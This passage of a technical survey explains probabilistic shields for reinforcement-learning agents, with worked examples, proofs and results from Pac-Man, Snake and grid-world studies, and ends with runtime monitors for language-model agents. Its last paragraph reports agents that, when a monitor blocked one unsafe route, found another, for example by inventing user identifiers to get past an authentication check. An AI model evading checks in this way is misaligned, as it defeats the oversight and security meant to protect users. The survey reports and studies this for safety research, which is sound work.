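Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. The method works well here because the danger is concentrated in a place the designers could identify in advance, unlike in Pac-Man, where the ghosts can corner him almost anywhere.

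### Treating opponents separately

Checking each opponent separately shrinks the problem most. A maze with 200 free cells and four ghosts has 200⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹¹, combinations of positions. Four models with one ghost each have 4 × 200² = 160,000 in total. Jansen and colleagues combine the separate risks by the inclusion–exclusion principle, on the grounds that collisions with different ghosts are statistically independent. For two ghosts with risks of 0.1 and 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28.

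This is correct if the agent's route is already fixed. But a safety value assumes that the agent takes the safest actions afterwards, and the safest actions against one opponent may be wrong against another. The following counterexample follows from their definitions but is not in their paper. A robot can step through a one-way door into the middle of a corridor. One pursuer then approaches from the left end and another from the right.

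| Pursuers in the model | Best move after entering | Risk of entering |
|---|---|---|
| left only | go right | 0 |
| right only | go left | 0 |
| separate risks combined | – | 0 + 0 − 0 × 0 = 0 |
| both together | no move helps | 1 |

A shield that combines the separate risks would rate the door as perfectly safe, although the robot is certain to be caught.

If the opponents move independently of each other, the combined risk can be too low but never too high, so any error makes the robot look safer than it is. This follows from the recursion. When the robot moves, it has to find one move that works against both pursuers, while the separate calculations can each use a different one. When the pursuers move, their probabilities multiply. Checking nearby opponents in pairs would reveal the trap in the corridor, but not a trap that takes three pursuers.

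### How much the shield helped Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man experiments, the agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It lost one point per step and 500 when a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues again trained agents for 300 episodes with and without a shield. The results cover all of training, not just the final policies.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Win rate without / with shield | Average score without / with shield |
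|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | 0.04 / 0.84 | −360 / 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | 0.04 / 0.40 | −196 / 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | 0.01 / 0.07 | −221 / −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | 0 / 0 | −129 / 340 |

The shield helps a great deal with one ghost and much less with three. With four ghosts neither agent ever won, but the shield still kept Pac-Man alive for longer. Under the scoring rule, an average score of 340 with no wins means he collected more than 90 dots per game before a ghost caught him.

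Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results against three or four ghosts to encirclement, which the ten-step horizon is too short to prevent. Treating the ghosts separately may be another cause, because an encirclement is a larger version of the trap in the corridor and would not show up in the combined risks even with a longer horizon. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The mazes also got larger as the number of ghosts grew, so winning required more dots.

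The agents were simple and chose actions based on three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The shield used a model of how the ghosts move, which the unshielded agent did not have. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the shield's longer lookahead, and a more capable learner might gain less from the shield.

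### Computing values shortly before they are needed

Even with these reductions, most of the computed values may never be used, because the agent visits only a small part of the model. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out that computing everything in advance takes a long time and a lot of memory, and causes delays at run time when the shield has to search a huge database. Their alternative, online shielding, computes values only for states that the agent could soon reach.

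The method relies on the fact that many agents don't have to decide at every step. A robot that has entered a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the next crossing. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use this time as follows:

1. The robot chooses a corridor and sets off.
2. The shield builds a small model of everything that could happen until the robot arrives and for h rounds afterwards. Until the robot arrives, only the other agents make decisions.
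3. The model checker computes the lowest achievable risk for each route the robot could take from the next crossing.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that fail the threshold test.

Each state of the small model includes the number of rounds since the robot set off, so no run can return to an earlier state, which makes the model quick to solve. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring crossings. Otherwise the robot could enter a corridor and meet a danger that lies beyond the horizon but before its next decision.

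A route's risk is an average over the positions the other agents could be in when the robot arrives. Suppose another robot will be in the left or the right corridor with probability 0.5 each, and entering the same corridor means a collision. Both routes then have a risk of 0.5, so a relative threshold allows both. Once the shield observes which corridor the other robot entered, it can recalculate the risks as 1 for that corridor and 0 for the other. Könighofer and colleagues present such updates as an optional improvement when enough time remains, but in this example the shield can't block the dangerous route without one.

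Online shielding suits environments that are very large or that change during operation, because a new obstacle affects only the next small model. However, its computing time has no upper limit, so the robot may reach the crossing before the result is ready and must then be able to wait safely. If the robot has to decide at every step, as in the ledge example, the shield has almost no time to compute, and the many decisions also make the small models grow quickly. The designer also has no complete table of allowed actions to check in advance, so they can no longer query the highest crash probability under the shield.

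The 2022 study tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, using an agent trained with deep Q-learning. Shielded agents performed better than unshielded ones during training in every setting. But in most experiments, they behaved less safely than unshielded agents once the shield was turned off, because an agent that never experiences a collision does not learn to avoid one. Penalizing agents for blocked actions did not solve the problem. The shield therefore has to stay on, and it uses computing time for as long as the agent operates.

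### Storing a shield as a decision tree

A finished shield can be too large for the device that uses it, or too long for anyone to read. It can be stored instead as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is the obstacle less than 5 metres away?", that ends in a set of allowed actions. Neighbouring states often allow the same actions, so the tree can take up much less space than a table.

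Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm merges COSHY's cells into larger boxes. It starts with one cell and extends it one direction at a time. An extension is valid if all the cells in the box allow the same actions, the box doesn't overlap a finished one, and it doesn't cut a remaining region in two. When the box can't grow any further, the algorithm starts the next one. Besides the bouncing ball, they tried it on a circuit that raises the voltage of a direct current, where it reduced 136,800 cells to 571 regions in 21 seconds. The merged shield allows the same actions as the original.

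Choosing better variables can save even more storage, and it also saves computing time. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and speed instead of its height and speed, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough. The shield took 5 seconds to compute instead of 218, and the algorithm reduced it to 79 regions. Finding such variables requires understanding the physics.

Rieder and colleagues use trees to explain a shield to people. They split the explanation into three levels:

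- One tree sorts the states into four groups. In "safe" states every action passes, in "critical" states only some do, in "dangerous" states none do, and in "unsafe" states the violation has already happened.
- For a critical or dangerous state, another tree explains which actions the shield allows.
- For a blocked action, a third tree shows the most probable runs that end in a violation, enough of them for their total probability to exceed the threshold.

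In the ledge example with h = 3 and a risk limit of 0.08, A and D are safe, L is critical and X is unsafe. The third tree needs only the run from L to X, with probability 0.1, to explain why the shield blocks "cross". With h = 4, L becomes dangerous because neither action meets the risk limit.

Rieder and colleagues' largest example was a car that can change its speed on a three-lane highway. The shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. In the version with levels, the first tree had 57 nodes and the trees for individual groups of states had 45 on average. Computing the shields took at most 50 seconds, and learning a tree took at most 17. The trees classify every state correctly, so the explanation they give always matches what the shield does.

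The trees are this small partly because the user can supply helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. Rieder and colleagues want to automate this step. They have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations. The trees don't make the shield easier to compute, because the program needs the complete table before it can learn them. A tree that stores only the allowed actions works for only one threshold, so the designer must also keep the table of risks to loosen the shield during operation.

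## What if the probabilities are learned or wrong?

Safety values depend on the model's transition probabilities. In practice these come from measurements or guesses, so we need to know how much errors in them can change the safety values. We also need a way to build a shield when nobody knows the probabilities in advance.

### How far off can a safety value be?

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. If the robot slips on 10.5 per cent of its crossings but the model uses 10 per cent, the distance for "cross" is 0.005. If the distance is at most ε for every state and action, the model's probability of staying safe for h steps is off by at most h × ε.

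To show this, we fix a policy and replace the model's probabilities with the true ones, one step at a time:

1. Let p₀ be the probability of staying safe for h steps in the model. Let pₖ be the same probability if the first k steps follow the true probabilities and the rest follow the model, so pₕ is the true value.
2. The only difference between pₖ and pₖ₊₁ lies in step k + 1. The steps before it follow the true probabilities in both cases. The steps after it follow the model in both cases, so each next state has the same probability of staying safe from there.
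3. Both are therefore averages of the same numbers, all between 0 and 1, with different weights. If the weights are at most ε apart, the averages are too.
4. Getting from p₀ to pₕ takes h replacements, so the total change is at most h × ε.

The bound holds for every policy, including the best policy that starts with a given action, and that policy determines the action's safety value.

With ε = 0.005 and h = 14, the bound is 0.07. The TEMPEST shield from the earlier example allows crossing because crossing has a safety value of 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.89, but the true value could be as low as 0.83. To be sure that every allowed action has a true value of at least 0.89, we would have to raise the threshold to 0.96, and then no action in A or L would pass.

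The true error can come close to the bound. Suppose the robot slips on 10.5 per cent of crossings and a docked robot also crashes with probability 0.005 per step. The true 14-step risk of crossing is then 0.16 instead of 0.1. But if we know that a docked robot never leaves its station, only the slip probability can be wrong, and the error is at most 0.005. The bound does not use such knowledge because it allows for an error at every step.

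### Intervals instead of single probabilities

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of one number. The robust safety value of an action is its safety value if the true probabilities are the worst ones within these ranges. To compute it, we change one line of the recursion:

```
val(s, a, h) = min over p of  sum over s′ of  p(s′) × best(s′, h − 1)
```

Here p can be any probability distribution over next states within the intervals. The calculation assumes that an opponent, often called "nature", chooses the unknown probabilities after the agent chooses its action. Nature may choose different probabilities at every step, while the real ones are presumably fixed. This extra freedom can only lower the result, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

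Suppose we know only that backing off causes a crash with probability between 0.03 and 0.08. The table shows its risk under three assumptions. Crossing has a risk of 0.1 under all three.

| Horizon h | Lowest crash probability (0.03) | Original model (0.05) | Highest crash probability (0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.0446 | 0.0738 | 0.1168 |
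| 4 | 0.0518 | 0.0856 | 0.1352 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.1028 | 0.1536 |

The worst-case risk for three steps is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.04 = 0.1168, where 0.04 is the worst-case risk of waiting in A for two steps. Crossing is therefore safer from h = 3 on, instead of from h = 5. With γ = 0.89 and h = 3, a shield built on the original model allows both actions, but a robust shield allows only "cross".

With more than two outcomes, the worst distribution takes slightly more work to find. Suppose backing off leads to a crash with probability 0.03 to 0.08, leaves the robot at the ledge with probability 0.10 to 0.20, and takes it to A with probability 0.80 to 0.90. We first give each outcome its lower limit, which uses up 0.93. We then add as much of the remaining 0.07 as we can to the crash, the most dangerous outcome, which reaches its upper limit of 0.08. The last 0.02 goes to the ledge, the next most dangerous.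 PRISM and Storm can compute robust values.

A shield can also use the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. Brorholt and colleagues call this an optimistic shield. If an action leads to an unsafe state with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and the limit is 0.2, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it.

### Where the intervals come from

Intervals usually come from counting. If the robot has backed off N times, the share of retreats that ended in a crash is an estimate of the crash probability, and statistics provides a margin around it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

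```
margin = sqrt( ln(2 × m / δ) / (2 × N) )
```

where m is the number of transitions whose probabilities we have to estimate, and δ is the acceptable probability that any interval misses its true value. Dividing δ among the transitions makes the guarantee cover the whole model at once. In the ledge example, "wait", "back" and "cross" have two outcomes each, so m = 6.

With δ = 0.1, the interval from 0.03 to 0.08 would require about 3,800 retreats, some 200 of which would end in a crash. Reducing the margin to 0.005, the value of ε in the first example, would take about 96,000 tries of each action. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that other methods can give tighter intervals. The inequality requires many more samples than necessary, especially when probabilities are small. By the usual normal approximation, about 480 retreats would be enough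 for the interval from 0.03 to 0.08.

The next table shows how a robust shield with h = 3 and γ = 0.89 changes as data accumulate, assuming the observed frequencies match the true probabilities.

| Tries per action | Margin | Worst-case risk of "back" | Worst-case risk of "cross" | Allowed at the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.311 | 0.255 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.149 | none |
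| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.115 | back |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.081 | 0.105 | both |

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the dataset, every interval contains the true probability, and in that case every action that passes the test meets the limit. With δ = 0.1, up to one dataset in ten may produce a model with at least one wrong interval, and we cannot tell from the model whether its dataset is one of these.

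The method also requires the graph of the MDP, which lists the possible next states for each action. The program gives each transition in the graph a small positive probability, even if it has never occurred in the data. If the graph omits a possible outcome, that outcome has probability zero in every version of the model, and widening the intervals does not correct this.

### Shields from a fixed dataset

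Galesloot and colleagues developed their shield for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. The data come from an existing policy, and the aim is to find a better one. A common method improves the existing policy only where the data are plentiful and copies it everywhere else. This is safe only if the existing policy was safe. The shield removes the need for that assumption by blocking dangerous actions in the existing policy as well, and dividing their probability equally among the allowed ones.

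The requirement here is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, with no time limit. The tests used four environments: random MDPs with 50 states, a boat near a waterfall (26 states), a frozen lake with holes (64 states) and a small Pac-Man maze with two ghosts (about 118,000 states). The risk limit was 0.01 for Pac-Man and 0.2 for the others, with δ = 0.1. The team ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward and the average of the ten worst runs.

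With little data, the shielded methods consistently did better on both measures. In Pac-Man, the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average reward than the unshielded runs did overall. On the frozen lake, policies learned from small datasets never reached the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded ones avoided the holes and the unshielded ones fell in. With large datasets, the difference mostly disappeared.

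In some environments, the old policy with the shield performed worse when the dataset was larger. More data narrow the intervals, so more actions pass the same threshold, including some that the shield had correctly blocked. A designer who chooses a lenient threshold to compensate for wide intervals should therefore tighten it as data accumulate.

### Learning the probabilities during training

An agent that can act in its environment can collect the data itself. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues starts with only the graph and repeats the following steps:

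1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield, and the program counts every transition.
2. The program estimates the probabilities from all the counts so far.
3. PRISM computes new safety values, here with a horizon of 100 steps, and the new shield replaces the old one.

The team compared three ways of estimating the probabilities: single numbers, Hoeffding intervals, and "linearly updating intervals", their default. The default method starts with a wide interval for each probability and gives it the weight of five to ten imaginary observations. If the interval for a crash starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and the robot then crashes on 5 of 100 retreats, the new interval is 0.046 to 0.135. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0 to 0.205 for the same data.

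The narrower intervals make the shield useful sooner, but only the Hoeffding intervals have a guarantee for finite data. The updated intervals shrink in proportion to 1/N, while the random error in the data shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. After 10,000 retreats with a true crash probability of 0.05, the upper end of the updated interval would be too low about a third of the time, though only slightly.

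The tests covered five environments, with 100 repetitions for each setting. The table shows how often the final policy became unsafe with the default settings.

| Environment | States | Task | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft | 1,665 | keep a vertical distance from another plane | 8.3% |
| antlion | 400 | get past a predator to a goal | 4.5% |
| sinkholes | 400 | reach goals without falling into holes | 3.6% |
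| crossroads | 202 | choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one | 0% |
| gravity | 2,000 | visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes at the crossroads and 99.2 per cent near the gravity well, despite large penalties for violations. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it was unsafe in 4.5 per cent of episodes near the gravity well, so the learned model was good enough there. But the adaptive shield was more restrictive, and the agent earned an average reward of 8.27 with it, compared with 19.86 with the shield computed from the true probabilities.

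For a learned model, the h × ε bound is tighter at short horizons, but in these tests short horizons were less safe than long ones. At the crossroads, the agent took the risky road with every horizon up to 75 steps and the safe road from 100 steps on. Near the gravity well, the rate of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1 per cent at six steps to 1.5 per cent at 200, but the reward also fell, from 24.61 to 1.24.

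Updating the shield more often had opposite effects on safety in different environments. Updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the rate of unsafe episodes from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent in the aircraft task. Near the gravity well, the rate fell from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the agent then received almost no reward.

A robust shield can also keep the agent on a bad route. The agent visits the first route it finds more often than other routes, so the intervals along that route narrow and it looks safer than unexplored alternatives. Brorholt and colleagues observed this in the aircraft task.

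### Protection before there are enough data

At first, a robust shield has almost no information about the probabilities, so it can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried. At the ledge, both "back" and "cross" have a worst-case risk of nearly 1, so neither passes the test. The fallback rule then allows every action that is about as safe as the best one. Here it allows both, so the most pessimistic model gives the robot no protection.

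If the robot could hold on to a handrail without danger, the graph alone would show that holding on is safe. The shield would then block both other actions from the start, as a classical shield would, so the robot would never collect the data that could show that crossing is acceptable.

For this reason, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of its steps and choose any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in the antlion and gravity environments. But with unrestricted choices, the shield doesn't cover every step of training. Somebody would have to decide whether random actions are acceptable in a physical system.

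### Learning the states as well

Tappler and colleagues studied the case where even the graph is unknown. Their shield learns an MDP from recorded runs with an algorithm called IOALERGIA:

1. A function supplied by the user reduces each observation to what matters for safety. In their grid worlds, this is the type of terrain and which neighbouring cells contain a pit.
2. The algorithm arranges the recorded runs in a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch, and counts how many runs pass through each branch.
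3. It merges two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between what happened after them. The merged points become the states of the MDP.
4. It turns the counts into probabilities.

TEMPEST then computes a shield from the learned model, here with a horizon of two steps and a relative threshold of 0.95. While the agent acts, the shield tracks the current state by following the agent's actions and observations through the learned model.

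The first model has a single state that no action leaves, so the first shield allows every action and the agent has no protection for its first 1,000 episodes. During the rest of training, the method assumes that an untried action has no effect, so the agent is free to explore it. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that an untried action causes a violation.

They tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds (three layouts in eight sizes each), with 30,000 episodes per run and 30 repetitions. In the "zigzag" layout, where the shortest route runs past the pits, the shield made no difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently by the end of training.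 In a second layout, with the pits farther from the best route, the shield had almost no effect at any size.

The results varied widely between repetitions. In the largest zigzag world, some shielded agents were still often falling into pits at the end of training, possibly because the learned model had merged situations that differ in safety. The h × ε bound doesn't cover this kind of error, because it applies only when the model has the right states.

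### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

Similar methods have begun to appear for agents that use a large language model to choose their actions. No one can write down the transition probabilities of such an agent, but its runs are easy to record. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain from these records and use it to warn of danger:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
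2. The program counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs. It adds one imaginary observation for every transition the expert considers possible, so that a rare event doesn't get probability zero.
3. PRISM computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, starting from its current one.
4. If this probability falls below a threshold, the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

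The household tests used simulated tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each chain came from 30 recorded runs.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

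Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but it also keeps the agent from completing most of its tasks. Adding a warning to the prompt preserves four fifths of the completed tasks and removes about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour. Some remains because the agent can ignore the warning.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe drives and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance. The longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because it required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

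Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of a violation to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, would take between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests. A guarantee for all properties of the household chains would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. With so few runs, the imaginary observations also affect the estimates. If a state has occurred eight times and has three possible successors, an unsafe successor that has never occurred gets a probability of 1/11, or 9 per cent.

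The predictions also depend on the expert's choice of statements. One requirement in the study is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The chain for it records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. All three values are the same one minute after the agent leaves as they are one minute before the limit, so the chain gives the same probability of a violation at both times, and more runs would not fix this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees don't cover a poor choice of statements, and name better ways of finding statements as future work.

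### Why a warning is not a set of safe actions

A Markov chain has one distribution per state, which mixes the effects of all the actions the agent tends to take there. Suppose we record a robot that tosses a coin at the ledge to decide whether to back off or cross. The chain shows a crash probability of 0.075 at L, which is the average of the two actions' crash probabilities, 0.05 and 0.1. We can't recover those two numbers from the average. The monitor can warn that the robot is in a dangerous place, but it can't determine which action is safer.

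To obtain a safe-action set, the program would have to record the agent's actions and count the outcomes of each one separately, which gives an MDP. It would need enough data on every action in every state, including actions the agent rarely chooses. A language-model agent can write almost any command, so somebody would first have to group its commands into a manageable number of actions.

The chain does have one advantage over a safety value. It predicts what the agent will probably do next, while a safety value assumes the agent will act as safely as possible. But the prediction is valid only while the agent behaves as it did in the recordings. A new language model or the monitor's own warnings can change that behaviour.

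Probabilistic checking of such agents is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Thirteen used temporal logic, but only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, a system outside the 38 that learns an MDP while the agent runs and checks it with a probabilistic model checker. When three of the survey's authors later repeated the search, they found ten suitable papers that the review had missed, including AgentGuard, so the true share of studies using probabilistic models may be somewhat different.

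The survey also reports a problem that more accurate probabilities would not solve. In one study of agents that carry out customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check.
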